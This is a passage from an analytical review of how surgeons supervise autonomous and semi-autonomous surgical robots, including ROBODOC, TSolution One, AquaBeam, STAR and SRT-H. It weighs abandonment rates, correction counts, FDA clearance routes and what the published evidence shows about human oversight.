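Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement*, randomly assigned 154 patients to ROBODOC or manual surgery. *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty* describes the first 100 knee replacements with ROBODOC, all performed by one surgeon in Frankfurt. Nogalo, Meena and colleagues (2022), in *Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty*, reviewed 21 studies and found abandoned operations only with active robots, which cut by themselves. Their review includes the Singapore patients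 and a ROBODOC series by Chun and colleagues.

| Series | Robotic operations | Abandoned or finished by hand | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hips, Honl and colleagues | 74 | 13 (18%) | Failure of the system |
| Knees, Chun and colleagues | 100 | 22 (22%) | Several causes, 10 of the 22 after milling had begun |
| Knees, Singapore | 31 | 3 (10%) | One motor fault, two workspace errors |
| Knees, Frankfurt | 100 | 5 (5%) | Technical problems |

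Nogalo and colleagues list 62 robotic knees for Chun's series in one place but calculate its percentages from a total of 100. The 22% that Liow and colleagues cite is consistent with the total of 100.

According to the recorded reasons, these figures mostly reflect problems with the machine rather than surgeons refusing bad plans. A motor failed, or the knee was out of the robot's reach, and the surgeon had to take over. Such cases show that surgeons can finish an operation without the robot, but they provide little evidence about whether a surgeon would notice a robot cutting smoothly in the wrong place.

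The clearest sign of a hazard that a person could see comes from patients with haemophilia, whose joints are often badly deformed. *Mid-to Long-Term Survival of Total Knee Arthroplasty in Hemophilic Arthropathy* reports ten knee replacements in which surgeons abandoned the robot. In six, registration failed because the bone was so deformed that the landmarks did not exist. In the other four, the patellar tendon, which runs from the kneecap to the shin, got in the way during milling. If the robot could not recognise a tendon, someone in the room probably did. Even if people stopped the robot all four times, calculating a detection rate would also require the number of times a tendon strayed into the cutter's path and nobody stopped it.

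Stopping the robot partway can also harm the patient. Liow and colleagues report that one of their 31 robotic patients (3.2%) needed early repeat surgery because of technical errors after the team abandoned the robot. The shin component was too far to one side, and surgeons had to replace it after 20 months. A surgeon who suspects a small error halfway through milling therefore has to weigh it against the risk of a hurried manual finish. Surgeons do have the power to refuse, but it is most useful before the first cut.

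### Good results and good supervision

THINK Surgical's application to the FDA includes a trial of the TSolution One with 115 patients at six American sites. None of the patients had any of the seven serious complications that the investigators had chosen in advance. In 15 patients (13.0%), the leg's alignment was off by more than 3°, compared with 32% in published reports on manual surgery. The trial had no control group, so differences in patients or surgeons could explain part of the improvement.

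The two percentages also measure slightly different things. The trial counted deviations from each patient's own plan, whereas the 32% counts deviations from a straight leg. If a surgeon approved a poor plan and the robot followed it exactly, the trial would record a success. That is a reasonable test of a cutting machine, but it doesn't test the surgeon's judgment in approving the plan. The summary, which Innolitics reproduces in full, does not give how many plans surgeons corrected or how often they pressed the stop button.

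Honl and colleagues' trial suggests that a surgical robot's accuracy is not enough to judge its safety. ROBODOC placed hip implants more accurately than surgeons did by hand. The average difference in leg length was 0.18 cm after robotic surgery and 0.96 cm after manual surgery, and the implant stem was straighter. But the new hip dislocated in 11 of the 61 patients whose robotic operation was completed, compared with 3 of 80 in the manual group. Eight of the 61 needed repeat surgery for dislocation or a pronounced limp, and in every repeat operation the surgeons found a rupture in the tendon of the gluteus medius, a muscle that steadies the hip. Honl and colleagues attribute the dislocations to muscle damage, which may have been caused by the cutter or by making room for it. In either case, the robot accurately followed an approved plan with a surgeon present, and tissue outside the plan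 was still harmed.

The injuries in Nogalo and colleagues' review suggest the same. Two studies of active robots reported seven injuries in 82 operations, including a ruptured patellar tendon and nerve damage. With a semi-active robot, the surgeon moves the tool and feels resistance at the boundaries. The only study that reported injuries with this type had one in 111 operations. Perhaps a surgeon holding the tool protects soft tissue better than one watching it. But this is weak evidence, because the active-robot studies date from 2007 and 2012 and the semi-active study from 2021, and the comparison leaves out studies without injuries.

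The most useful evidence on AquaBeam concerns inexperienced surgeons. *Reproducibility of Aquablation outcomes across surgeon experience levels* compares eight trials and finds very similar symptom relief whether or not the surgeons had experience with the procedure. Experienced surgeons may have achieved better urine flow, but the comparison is only descriptive. According to *WATER versus WATER II 5‐year update*, 14 of the 17 sites in the first large trial had never used the machine. If beginners get nearly the same results as experts, much of the benefit probably comes from the robot and the standard procedure, so good average results cannot be credited to skilled supervision. They don't show that supervision is useless either, because every patient had a supervising surgeon, and preventing one injury in hundreds of operations would hardly change an average symptom score.

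Reports of harm, which the FDA collects in a public database called MAUDE, are a more natural place to look for failed supervision. *Aquablation prostatic urethral lift and transurethral water vapor therapy* found 102 reports on the waterjet treatment, 79 of them severe or life-threatening. Thirty-two patients needed a blood transfusion and four had a perforated rectum. Errors in the robot's motion accounted for eight reports. Heidenberg, Nethery and colleagues (2024), in *Are adverse events during surgery for benign prostatic hyperplasia device related?*, examined 873 reports on several prostate treatments and found no link between serious complications and a reported malfunction of the device. So a surgeon who relies on the machine to signal a fault will miss many serious complications, because the machine may be working as designed. No supervisor could prevent all of this harm, however,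 because bleeding is a known risk of removing prostate tissue, even with a perfect map.

MAUDE cannot show how common such harm is. According to *The role of manufacturer and user facility database in evaluating BPH*, many events go unreported and the database is unsuitable for calculating rates. MAUDE also cannot show how often supervision works, since a surgeon who spots a bad boundary and redraws it has no adverse event to report. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* counted 71 conversions to manual surgery in 521 reports from 2017 to 2021, which covered all makes of hip robot. The most common event was a hardware failure during the operation (304 of 546 events).

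These sources don't report how often surgeons catch an error in the plan or registration before the robot cuts. THINK Surgical, which already tests the robot's cutting accuracy and tries out the procedure on cadavers, could measure this with a seeded-error test. It could give surgeons a cadaver knee with a flawed plan, or with a registration tilted by 3°, and count how many stop before the first cut. The application reports no test of this kind.

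### The surgeon as the FDA's safeguard

The FDA holds that surgeons directly and continuously control every robot it clears. Lee and colleagues conclude that, on this view, the surgeon is entirely responsible for the safety of the procedure and has to keep up training on each model. The application for the TSolution One uses looser wording, in which the robot carries out the plan "under the direction of the surgeon". This is a fairer description because the surgeon decides only whether the robot continues during milling.

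Manufacturers can bring these robots to market by two main routes. In the first, called 510(k), the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate, usually without clinical trials. Forty-four of the 49 robots took this route. The other five, including AquaBeam in 2017, took the De Novo route, in which the FDA assesses the risk of a device with no predicate and creates a new device type for it. The FDA's *Classification of the Fluid Jet System for Prostate Tissue Removal* put AquaBeam's device type in class II, for moderate risk, with special requirements. A De Novo device can then serve as a predicate, and the FDA later cleared HYDROS under AquaBeam's device type.

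The TSolution One shows how broadly equivalence can be interpreted. It is legally a "stereotaxic instrument", which the regulation defines as a rigid frame for guiding probes into the brain or other parts of the nervous system. The predicate for the knee version was an earlier version for hips, and THINK Surgical argued that knees raised no new types of safety question. Each step may be small and sensible, but a series of them can lead to a much more complex device that never had a full review, which critics call predicate creep. The knee application did include a clinical trial, which many 510(k) applications don't.

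Lee and colleagues observe that surgeons manage the risk of current level 2 and 3 robots by reviewing and deciding what the machine will do, and they think this may be adequate for now. The case for this is good. The surgeon knows the patient, has time to inspect a plan for a rigid bone, and can stop the cutter. There is also one identifiable person who answers for the result. The stricter alternative, premarket approval for high-risk devices, takes far more time and money, and Lee and colleagues expect it would hold back smaller companies and specialties with small markets.

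The case against it is that the FDA relies on the surgeon at every stage, while the surgeon's ability to catch an error varies greatly from stage to stage. That ability is strong during planning but weak at registration, where a wrong match can look right. During milling, it depends on what the surgeon can see and how quickly they react. Making the surgeon responsible for all three stages doesn't make errors easier to detect. The surgeon may also lack basic information about the machine. Lee and colleagues found three robots, including the level 3 ARTAS iX, whose makers advertised machine learning that the FDA's summary documents did not mention.

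This evidence makes it easier to argue that surgeons control the plan than that they control its execution. Lee and colleagues want the requirements for equivalence to include clinical evidence of safety as robots gain autonomy. If a robot's safety case depends on a surgeon watching it, that evidence should include how often surgeons catch its mistakes.

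## The STAR experiments in supervised bowel surgery

Bowel tissue moves during surgery, so a plan for sewing it can go out of date between one stitch and the next, unlike a plan for cutting bone. Engineers and surgeons at Children's National Hospital in Washington and Johns Hopkins University therefore built the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) to plan during the operation, when a person also has to judge its plans. They counted how often the person corrected a stitch, so there is more evidence on the supervision of STAR than on that of the milling robots.

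STAR's task is anastomosis, joining two open ends of bowel with a ring of stitches. The main danger is a leak. According to Medical Xpress' *Scientists program robot for 'soft tissue' surgery* (2016), complications such as leaks along the seam occur in nearly 20% of colorectal operations. Axel Krieger and Justin Opfermann, two of STAR's developers, say in Robohub's *Interview with Axel Krieger and Justin Opfermann* (2022) that a single missed stitch can cause a leak. A patient may therefore still have a leak even if a supervisor catches most of the bad stitches.

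### The open operation of 2016

Shademan and colleagues published the first tests on live animals in *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* (2016). They operated on four pigs through an open incision and held the bowel still outside the body. People placed fluorescent markers on the tissue, a near-infrared camera tracked them, and the robot calculated a line of stitches between the markers. It then sewed while a person monitored each step.

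*Supervised autonomous in vivo robotic surgery on soft tissues is feasible*, from Children's National, reports that all four pigs survived without complications. In tests on pig bowel, STAR spaced its stitches more evenly than surgeons did, and its joins withstood nearly twice as much pressure as hand-sewn ones before leaking. But it took 35 to 57 minutes, while a surgeon sewing by hand through an open incision took eight.

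The robot completed 57.8% of the stitches without adjustment. Journalists rounded this to 60% but described it differently. Scientific American's *Robot Surgeon Successfully Sews Pig Intestine* gave it as 60% of the experiment, while Strickland wrote in *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* that STAR did the whole job alone in 60% of its trials. These are very different claims, because if a person adjusts 8 of the 20 stitches in a join, the robot has done 60% of the stitches alone but has not completed the join alone.

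Peter Kim, the surgeon who led the project, insisted that the robot could have managed without help. "We were like parents with a young child that was about to walk," he told reporters. He may have been right about some of the adjustments, but the team would have had to withhold them and test the joins to find out. His remark also suggests that the supervisors were watching closely. They had good reason to, since they were researchers observing their own invention in a handful of operations. A surgeon supervising a commercial robot for the two-hundredth time would probably be less attentive.

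Blake Hannaford, a surgical robotics researcher at the University of Washington, called the work a breakthrough but doubted its clinical value, because surgeons often join bowel with staplers that finish in seconds. The developers replied that they had picked the task as a proof of concept. The task is a good one for studying human control because testers can easily count the stitches and can check the join for leaks.

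### From a plan to a stitch in the 2022 system

The next version of STAR, described in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022), had to work through small ports in the abdominal wall. The bowel hung inside the abdomen and moved as the animal breathed. One robot arm held the suturing tool and another the cameras.

1. A surgeon cuts through the bowel and suspends the two ends from threads. The team puts fluorescent markers on the corners of the tissue.
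2. The operator requests a plan. A neural network follows the markers until the breathing pauses, and the camera system then measures the tissue in three dimensions.
3. The software draws up two plans. Both place stitches 3 mm apart, and one adds extra stitches at the corners, where it is difficult to get a tight seal.
4. The software filters out noise and predicts where the tool would collide with tissue. It discards unusable plans and generates new ones.
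5. The operator selects one of the two plans.
6. The robot moves to the first position and drives the needle through the tissue. It waits while an assistant clears the loose thread, then pulls the stitch tight.
7. The robot photographs the markers again. If any of them has moved more than 3 mm, the screen recommends a new plan, which the operator has to start and approve. Otherwise the screen reports that the old plan is still usable, and the operator can continue.
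8. If the stitch is in the wrong place or has caught only one of the two layers of tissue, the operator shifts the tool slightly and repeats it.

The team set the limit at 3 mm because a larger movement is more than half the size of the tool's jaw, so a stitch made to the old plan would be misplaced. The tissue stays still for about 1.1 seconds at the end of each breath, and the needle takes half a second to go through. An operator who notices a problem after the needle has started has practically no time to stop it, and can realistically intervene only before the needle fires or after the stitch is in.

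The operator follows all this on a flat video image, although the robot plans with a three-dimensional one. Saeidi and colleagues consider a flat image sufficient for supervision because the robot does the spatial work. But depth is harder to judge on a flat image, and some stitches had to be corrected because they were too shallow.

*Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, presented this as the first keyhole operation on soft tissue at level 3, conditional autonomy, on the scale of Yang and colleagues. The journal version describes the same system as having "enhanced autonomy" and calls Yang's categories broad and lacking in concrete measures. It also cites Haidegger's definitions, in which a level 3 robot completes most of a procedure under supervision. STAR fits both definitions of level 3, since the operator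 selects the plan and also watches the sewing. We can therefore learn something about each safeguard from the experiment, provided we keep the results for the two separate.

### Twenty corrections on artificial bowel

The team first tested STAR on five samples of artificial bowel. Four surgeons did the same task by hand with keyhole instruments and again with a da Vinci robot. A motor moved the samples up and down at 14 breaths a minute. The team loosened and retightened the supporting threads three times during each join to pull the tissue out of shape.

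| | STAR | Keyhole surgery by hand | da Vinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Stitches | 118 | 111 | 139 |
| Needle corrections per stitch | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| Average time (minutes) | 55.41 | 51.08 | 31.96 |
| Average gap between stitches (mm) | 3.05 | 2.28 | 1.58 |
| Standard deviation of the gap (mm) | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.65 |
| Deviation as a share of the average gap | 26% | 45% | 41% |
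| The same for the depth of the stitch | 30% | 54% | 33% |

STAR needed 20 corrections in 118 stitches, from which Saeidi and colleagues calculate that it placed 83.05% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt. The true figure may be closer to 85%, because the operator probably corrected a few stitches more than once. The reported standard deviation is 0.44 corrections per stitch, whereas one correction on each of 20 stitches would give 0.38.

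A more serious problem with reading 83% as the robot's accuracy is that the figure treats every stitch the operator didn't correct as correct. Like an approval rate, it therefore counts any mistakes the operator overlooked as successes.

The measurements of the finished joins are better evidence because they don't depend on the operator's judgement. STAR's stitches were on average almost exactly the planned 3 mm apart, and their spacing was the most consistent of the three methods relative to the average gap. The da Vinci surgeons' spacing varied less in millimetres, but they placed their stitches much closer together, and small gaps leave less room for variation. They had no 3 mm target and were told to sew as they would in a patient. It is fair to conclude that STAR kept well to its plan, with consistency at least comparable to that of skilled surgeons.

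The operator deserves part of the credit, since the finished joins include every stitch that a person repositioned. The paper understates these corrections by calling them slight. On average the operator moved the tool 3.1 mm, about the planned distance between two stitches, and the largest correction was 6 mm. Without the corrections, some stitches would have been about a full space out of position or would have missed a layer of bowel. Twelve of the 20 corrections came at corners, where the tool had trouble reaching the tissue.

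### Twenty-nine corrections in four pigs

The team then operated on four live pigs and examined the joins a week later. A surgeon operated on a fifth pig by hand with keyhole instruments, as a control. To test for leaks, the team raised the pressure inside the removed piece of bowel, but only to 1.2 pounds per square inch (psi) at most, because a burst would have spoiled the tissue for examination under the microscope.

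| Animal | Stitches | Corrections | Corrections per 100 stitches | Leak pressure (psi) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR 1 | 24 | 4 | 17 | 0.23 | 59.71 |
| STAR 2 | 17 | 7 | 41 | 0.12 | 55.64 |
| STAR 3 | 24 | 11 | 46 | 1.2 (limit of the test) | 65.73 |
| STAR 4 | 21 | 7 | 33 | 1.2 (limit of the test) | 67.03 |
| Control, by hand | 21 | 9 | 43 | 1.2 (limit of the test) | 25.6 |

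STAR placed 86 stitches with 29 corrections, so 66.28% were right the first time by the team's count. The correction rate was twice that on artificial bowel, and the average correction grew to 3.85 mm, with a maximum of 8.15 mm. Saeidi and colleagues attribute the increase to conditions that artificial bowel does not reproduce. The pigs differed in size, which affected the tool's reach. Gas leaked from the abdomen, swollen tissue didn't fit into the tool's jaw, and the tool bent where it passed through the port.

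Press accounts often give the more favorable number. A summary in OR Manager (2025) describes fully autonomous operations in animals and reports that STAR placed nearly six stitches before it needed a correction. That matches the result on artificial bowel (118 ÷ 20 = 5.9), but in the pigs the operator made a correction for every three stitches (86 ÷ 29 = 3.0). The Healthcare in Europe headline *Robot performs first laparoscopic surgery without human help* leaves out the corrections, and the review *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* describes STAR as needing only human approval of the plan. Anyone who relied on these accounts would think the operator had nothing to do after approving the plan.

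The leak pressures are also less reassuring than their average of 0.69 psi suggests. Two of STAR's four joins reached the limit of the test, and the other two leaked at about a fifth and a tenth of that pressure. All four pigs survived the week, and their healing looked no different from the control's under the microscope. But the paper's conclusion that STAR could match expert surgeons in making leak-free joins is generous, because half of STAR's joins leaked at lower pressures than the only hand-sewn one withstood.

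With only one control animal, it is just as hard to conclude that STAR did worse. If hand-sewn joins also reached the limit only half the time, a single control would still have a 50% chance of reaching it, so this result cannot distinguish an excellent surgeon from one no better than STAR. The correction rates are equally inconclusive. The surgeon needed nine corrections in 21 stitches, and would have needed about seven at STAR's rate. One fast operation is also weak evidence about surgeons in general, although the gap in operating time looks more convincing than the other differences. On artificial bowel, the times for keyhole surgery by hand had a standard deviation of almost 33 minutes.

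The control shows that a surgeon could make a sound join in a pig with this preparation and aftercare, which makes it less likely that the preparation alone explains the two weak joins. It doesn't show how much results vary between surgeons or between pigs. The team limited the number of animals for ethical reasons and had no da Vinci it could use on pigs, so it made the detailed comparison on artificial bowel, where it could measure stitches that a week of healing would have obscured. Healthcare in Europe quotes the senior author as saying that STAR did significantly better than humans in the four animals, but that claim goes beyond what one control can support. The review *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, which ranks STAR as the most advanced preclinical example of its kind, also presents the more consistent spacing and depth as results from the pigs rather than from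 the artificial bowel.

The operator made by far the fewest corrections in Pig 1, four in 24 stitches, yet the join leaked at 0.23 psi. The operator may have missed a bad stitch, or every stitch may have been fine and the tissue healed poorly. Pig 3 needed the most help, and its join reached the limit. Four animals are far too few to establish a pattern, but they show that few corrections do not guarantee a good join.

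### The time that supervision took

On artificial bowel, STAR took 55.41 minutes per join, while the da Vinci took 31.96. Saeidi and colleagues attribute most of the difference to planning and supervision, which added 19.66 minutes, or 35% of STAR's total time. Without that added time, STAR would have taken 35.75 minutes, close to the da Vinci's time.

Having a person involved accounts for only part of the 19.66 minutes. The time also includes making new plans after the tissue moved, which means driving the camera forward, measuring, calculating and driving the camera back. A robot without a supervisor would have to do that too. In the pigs, on average, planning took 8.5 minutes for three plans and supervision took 10.2 minutes.

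| | Minutes per pig | Share of the 62.03 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8.5 | 14% |
| Supervision | 10.2 | 16% |
| Both together | 18.7 | 30% |

Supervision therefore took about a sixth of the total operating time. The team made 29 corrections in four animals, or about seven per animal, so each correction took an average of at most 1.4 minutes. The true figure is probably lower, because the team also had to approve each needle in the pigs, and some of that time may be included in the 10.2 minutes of supervision. Even without planning and supervision, STAR would have needed 43 minutes, compared with 25.6 for the surgeon, partly because the team limited the robot's speed to protect the tissue.

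The recorded times also leave out most of the human work. They count supervision only when the robot had to wait for the operator, but the operator also had to watch while the robot sewed, which took up most of the hour. An assistant cleared the thread after every stitch. The whole procedure took about four hours because people had to open the abdomen for the instruments, cut and suspend the bowel, attach the markers and close the wounds. Using this version of STAR would not save a hospital any of its surgeons' time.

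### Which of the operator's decisions mattered

The operator made a real contribution by correcting the robot during sewing. The operator changed about one stitch in six on artificial bowel and about one in three in the pigs, typically by several millimetres, which shows that the operator was not simply approving every stitch. Problems could also be fixed by repeating a stitch, which takes a minute or so, whereas a fault on a milling robot may require abandoning the operation.

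It is harder to establish how much the corrections improved the result, because nobody let STAR finish a join without them. The closest comparison comes from a separate experiment in which a surgeon and STAR shared the sewing. *Roadmap to Autonomous Surgery* (2022) reports that the robot alone placed stitches with 94.74% accuracy, which rose to 98.1% when a person intervened 25% of the time. If accuracy here means the share of well-placed stitches, the person reduced bad stitches from 5.3 to 1.9 per hundred, a drop of nearly two thirds. Effective oversight should produce this kind of improvement, but the person in this experiment took part in the sewing, so the result doesn't show the effect of approving plans.

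In the pig experiments, the team added human checks to protect the animals. The operator fine-tuned the robot's position before the first stitch and approved each firing of the needle. The team also reduced the number of plans to choose from and how often the robot replanned. When a mistake could hurt a living animal, the developers relied less on plan approval and added action approval. This was a sensible precaution, and it suggests they did not fully trust an approved plan. It also complicates the comparison with artificial bowel, because some of the increase in corrections may have come from the harder conditions and some from giving the operator a formal chance to object before each firing.

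The evidence for plan approval is much weaker. The same software produced both plans from the same markers and tissue measurement, and they differed only in the extra stitches at the corners. The software had already removed plans it classified as unusable, so an operator who chose between the remaining two at random would usually have picked a reasonable one. The good results therefore can't show that the operator's choice protected anyone. The paper's technical description mentions one case in which the operator had more to decide. If the software predicted too many collisions between tool and tissue, it displayed a warning, and the operator could ask for a new plan. Even then, the software had already detected the problem, and the operator only had to decide whether to trust the warning.

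An operator is most useful for errors that the software cannot find. If a marker sat 4 mm from the true corner of the bowel, the software would plan from the wrong corner. Its later check for movement would miss the error, since it only compares the markers with their own earlier positions. The network that detects pauses in breathing could also cause errors. It was wrong in about 8% of tests on artificial tissue and 10% of the images from live pigs. If the software measures the tissue while it is still moving, the picture is blurred, which the noise filter should catch but might not. In either case, the operator would have to compare the plan with the bowel and notice that it doesn't fit. The results of the two experiments don't show whether an operator ever did this.

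This gap matters because the developers want to remove the other safeguard. Saeidi and colleagues plan to add a sensor at the tool's tip to confirm that both layers of bowel are in the jaw, which would relieve the operator of one monitoring task. In Knowable Magazine's *Handing the surgeon's scalpel to a robot*, Opfermann reports success rates in the high 90s in newer trials and expects that the person may eventually only need to approve the plan and watch. He says most of the remaining problems occurred at corners. That was true on artificial bowel, but in the pigs 15 of the 29 corrections were elsewhere.

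Even if a robot placed 98% of stitches correctly, the operator would still have work to do. In a join of 24 stitches, the chance that all are right would be 0.98 to the power of 24, or about 62%, assuming that errors are independent. Nearly four joins in ten would contain at least one stitch that needs correcting. Finding it among the good ones would be harder than supervising a robot that needs help with every third stitch. A later robot from the same laboratory, built to remove gallbladders, makes more of its own decisions.

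The STAR team could have tested plan approval without much extra equipment by planting errors for the operator to catch. It was already disturbing the artificial bowel three times per join to see whether the robot would cope. In some joins, the team could have shown the operator a plan with a 6 mm gap between two stitches, or one based on a misplaced marker. In others, it could have moved the tissue by 5 mm and suppressed the warning. Mixing in sound plans would have shown how often the operator raised a false alarm.

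The important result would be when the operator noticed each error. A gap caught on the planning screen would support plan approval. A gap caught just before the needle fired would show that the approval had failed and the later check had worked. If the operator noticed the gap only in the finished seam, the patient would need a repair. A leak test would expose the errors nobody noticed and show how many of the stitches in the 83% were really good.

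Such a test would need more than the five joins that STAR sewed on artificial bowel. If an operator caught ten out of ten planted errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If the operator caught 30 out of 30, the limit would fall to about 10%. With two planted errors per join and an hour per join, testing 30 errors would take 15 hours of sewing and would not require animals.

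## A robot that plans as it operates

STAR's operator could look at a finished plan before the robot began stitching. The same laboratory's next robot, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H), works out its movements a few seconds at a time, so its operator has no complete plan to look at beforehand. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on the middle part of a gallbladder removal. Before the gallbladder can come out, a surgeon has to seal and cut the cystic duct, a small tube that carries bile, and the cystic artery. SRT-H puts three clips on each and then cuts between them.

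### From images to words to movement

The system runs on a da Vinci robot with extra cameras on the instruments. Its software consists of two neural networks, which roboticists call policies because they determine what the robot does next. The high-level policy issues instructions in words, and the low-level policy turns them into movement. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the experiment, the high-level policy takes in the five latest images from the endoscope every three seconds and produces three outputs:

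1. A task instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube".
2. A corrective instruction of one of 18 kinds, such as "move the right gripper away from me".
3. A correction flag, which is either true or false.

The low-level policy receives the task instruction if the flag is false and the corrective instruction if it is true. It uses that instruction and the camera images to generate about two seconds of movement. For example, if the clip applier stops short of the duct, the flag should switch to true and the corrective instruction should bring the tool closer. The policy then receives the task instruction again.

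Both policies were trained by imitation learning, in which a network learns from recordings of people doing a task to reproduce what they did in similar situations. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the recordings, which cover about 20 hours of work on 34 gallbladders from dead pigs. Of the 18,343 demonstrations, 13,188 show a task done properly. The other 5,155 begin with a tool deliberately out of place and show how to recover.

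The team therefore had to anticipate the robot's mistakes. Axel Krieger, the senior researcher, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that this was probably the most complex part of the work. The robot has been trained to recover from errors its developers expected, which suggests it is most likely to need a human supervisor when it makes one they didn't expect.

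SRT-H learned from demonstrations by two research assistants who had no clinical role and were trained by a surgical resident. One of them recorded 94% of the demonstrations. The Robot Report wrote incorrectly that SRT-H learned from videos of university surgeons. The assistants' clipping was evidently good enough to copy, but the recordings contain little of the judgement an experienced surgeon would bring to a difficult case.

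### Eight gallbladders without a takeover

SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders it had not trained on, and nobody took over the arms. ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* reports an average of six self-corrections per operation. Newser's *Pig-Organ Trial Suggests AI Robot Surgeons Are Coming* (2025) reports that each operation took roughly five minutes.

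The self-corrections matter because a small chance of failure at each task adds up over 17 tasks, as it does over the stitches in a join. Eight successes out of eight is impressive, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 31% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

The team also compared the robot with one expert surgeon. Both performed the motions of the surgery with modified instruments that didn't clip or cut, so they could work on the same tissue. The robot moved more smoothly and over shorter distances but was nearly 41% slower. Krieger told Science Friday that the team ran the robot slowly so that they could intervene if something happened. A hospital that sped it up would give its supervisor less time to react.

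*SRT-H* (2025) also describes tests of the system without its corrective instructions, without its wrist cameras, without the later fine-tuning of its high-level policy, and with a single network in place of the two policies. Kim and colleagues conclude that using two policies made the robot better at recovering from bad positions. An earlier experiment outside surgery, *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), helps explain why the fine-tuning might matter. In that experiment, the high-level policy rarely issued corrections until the researchers fine-tuned it on corrections that people spoke while the robot was working.

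The "zero help" in ZME Science's title applies only to the control of the arms. SRT-H paused for a person to load each new clip and to swap the clip applier for scissors and back, seven pauses in all during the sequence of 17 tasks. At least for the training recordings, people had also dissected the tissue beforehand until both tubes were clearly visible, clamped the duct to keep bile in, and fixed the gallbladder in a nearly vertical position. They rejected about 10% of the specimens for unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. If the eight test specimens went through the same preparation, people had made much of the difficult judgement before the robot started.

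Dead tissue doesn't bleed, move with breathing, or fog the camera lens. The robot still succeeded when the team changed its starting position and added blood-like dye, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*. But dye only changes the tissue's color and doesn't well up and hide the duct as blood can. The wrist cameras are also too bulky for the ports used in keyhole surgery.

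The laboratory has since tested robotic cutting on harder anatomy. In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used gallbladders outside the body, including some in which the duct and artery had changed places or were not fully dissected. They warn that a policy trained only on artificial models can fail when the tissue looks different, and they found that adding videos of real tissue to the training helped substantially. For the cutting task, these videos came from the ImitateCholec recordings of dead pigs' gallbladders.

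### What is left for the supervisor

The order of the 17 tasks is known in advance, but the movements are not, so the surgeon has no plan of them to approve beforehand. The surgeon can watch, read the current instruction, correct the robot by voice or touchscreen, or stop it and take over. ZME Science places the robot at level 4, high autonomy with human supervision. The surgeon has a better way to refuse than with a milling robot, because a spoken correction doesn't require abandoning the robot. But there is little time to refuse, because the low-level policy acts on each instruction as soon as it arrives. The surgeon has to read the instruction, compare it with the tissue, and raise any objection while the tool is already moving.

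The pauses for changing tools give a surgeon a better chance to check the robot's work. SRT-H cannot cut until someone fits the scissors, and by then all three clips are in place and nothing is moving. The surgeon could use this pause to check that the clips are tight and on the right tube. This would amount to action approval for the cut, the one step that nobody can easily undo. But a nurse normally changes the tools, so the surgeon would have to make a habit of checking. An automatic tool changer would save staff time but remove the pause.

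### How much warning the words give

Instructions in words are most useful for catching a wrong step. If the screen shows "right tube" when the left tube has only two clips, a surgeon reading along can see that the robot has skipped a step. Such errors should be uncommon, because the high-level policy predicted the next step with 97% accuracy.

The text is much less useful for catching a bad movement. The project's videos show the clip applier aiming at both tubes at once, the clip applier overshooting its target, and the grasper missing the gallbladder. In each case the task instruction could have been correct even though the tool went to the wrong place. The text would show the problem only when the system issued a correction, so an error the software missed would produce no warning.

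The correction flag is too unreliable to serve as an alarm. It was 95% accurate, and the robot's system produces one every three seconds, or about 100 in a five-minute operation. If the accuracy was the same during the operations, about five flags per operation were wrong, compared with an average of six self-corrections. The corrective instruction was right only 70% of the time. The robot could still succeed because it got a new instruction three seconds later, but a surgeon who relied on the text would often have read the wrong direction.

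The wording of the instructions can also hide errors, because it refers to the "left tube" and the "right tube", typically the duct and the artery, instead of naming them. The most serious mistake would be to clip a tube that should stay intact, such as the main bile duct. If that duct lay on the left, the instruction would still look correct, and only a surgeon looking at the anatomy could catch the error.

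The three accuracy figures compare the high-level policy's output with labels that people attached to the recordings, so they don't measure whether the movement follows the words. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) gives a reason to check this. In its non-surgical experiments, a separate module adjusted the movements of a trained robot. Giving the module a different instruction changed the robot's success rate by at most 1.67 percentage points, while freezing its camera images lowered the rate by 10.67 to 16.11 points. The module's adjustments evidently depended on the camera images and hardly at all on the instruction, so a supervisor could have learned very little about the next movement from reading the instruction.

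SRT-H may well follow its instructions more closely, since its low-level policy has to carry out many different tasks and needs information about which one comes next. The team could test this by giving the robot opposite instructions, "closer to me" and "away from me", in the same scene and measuring where the gripper goes.

A spoken correction is more dependable if the software adds it directly to the movement. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026), a sentence such as "forward a little, down a little" briefly shifts the robot's motion in those directions. Most tasks succeeded with the first correction. When one failed, the researchers could revise the sentence and run the task again, but a surgeon can't do that while a clip is closing on an artery. The example correction also applied only from 2.6 to 2.8 seconds into the task, which would be very hard to time by voice.

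A picture of the robot's next movement might warn a surgeon better than a sentence. In *Surgical WAM*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that predicts the next endoscope images together with the robot's actions. They used the predictions to improve control, but a screen could also show the predicted images to a surgeon, who would see the tool heading for the wrong tube before it got there. The model succeeded in 77.8% of attempts at four simulated tasks but has not been tested on real tissue.

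### Live rabbits, with the surgeon setting the phase

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested a surgical robot on live rabbits and gave the surgeon a more active job. They attached sensors to a surgeon's hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four rabbits. A two-armed robot trained on these demonstrations then operated on four others, using an electrosurgical instrument, which cuts tissue with electric current.

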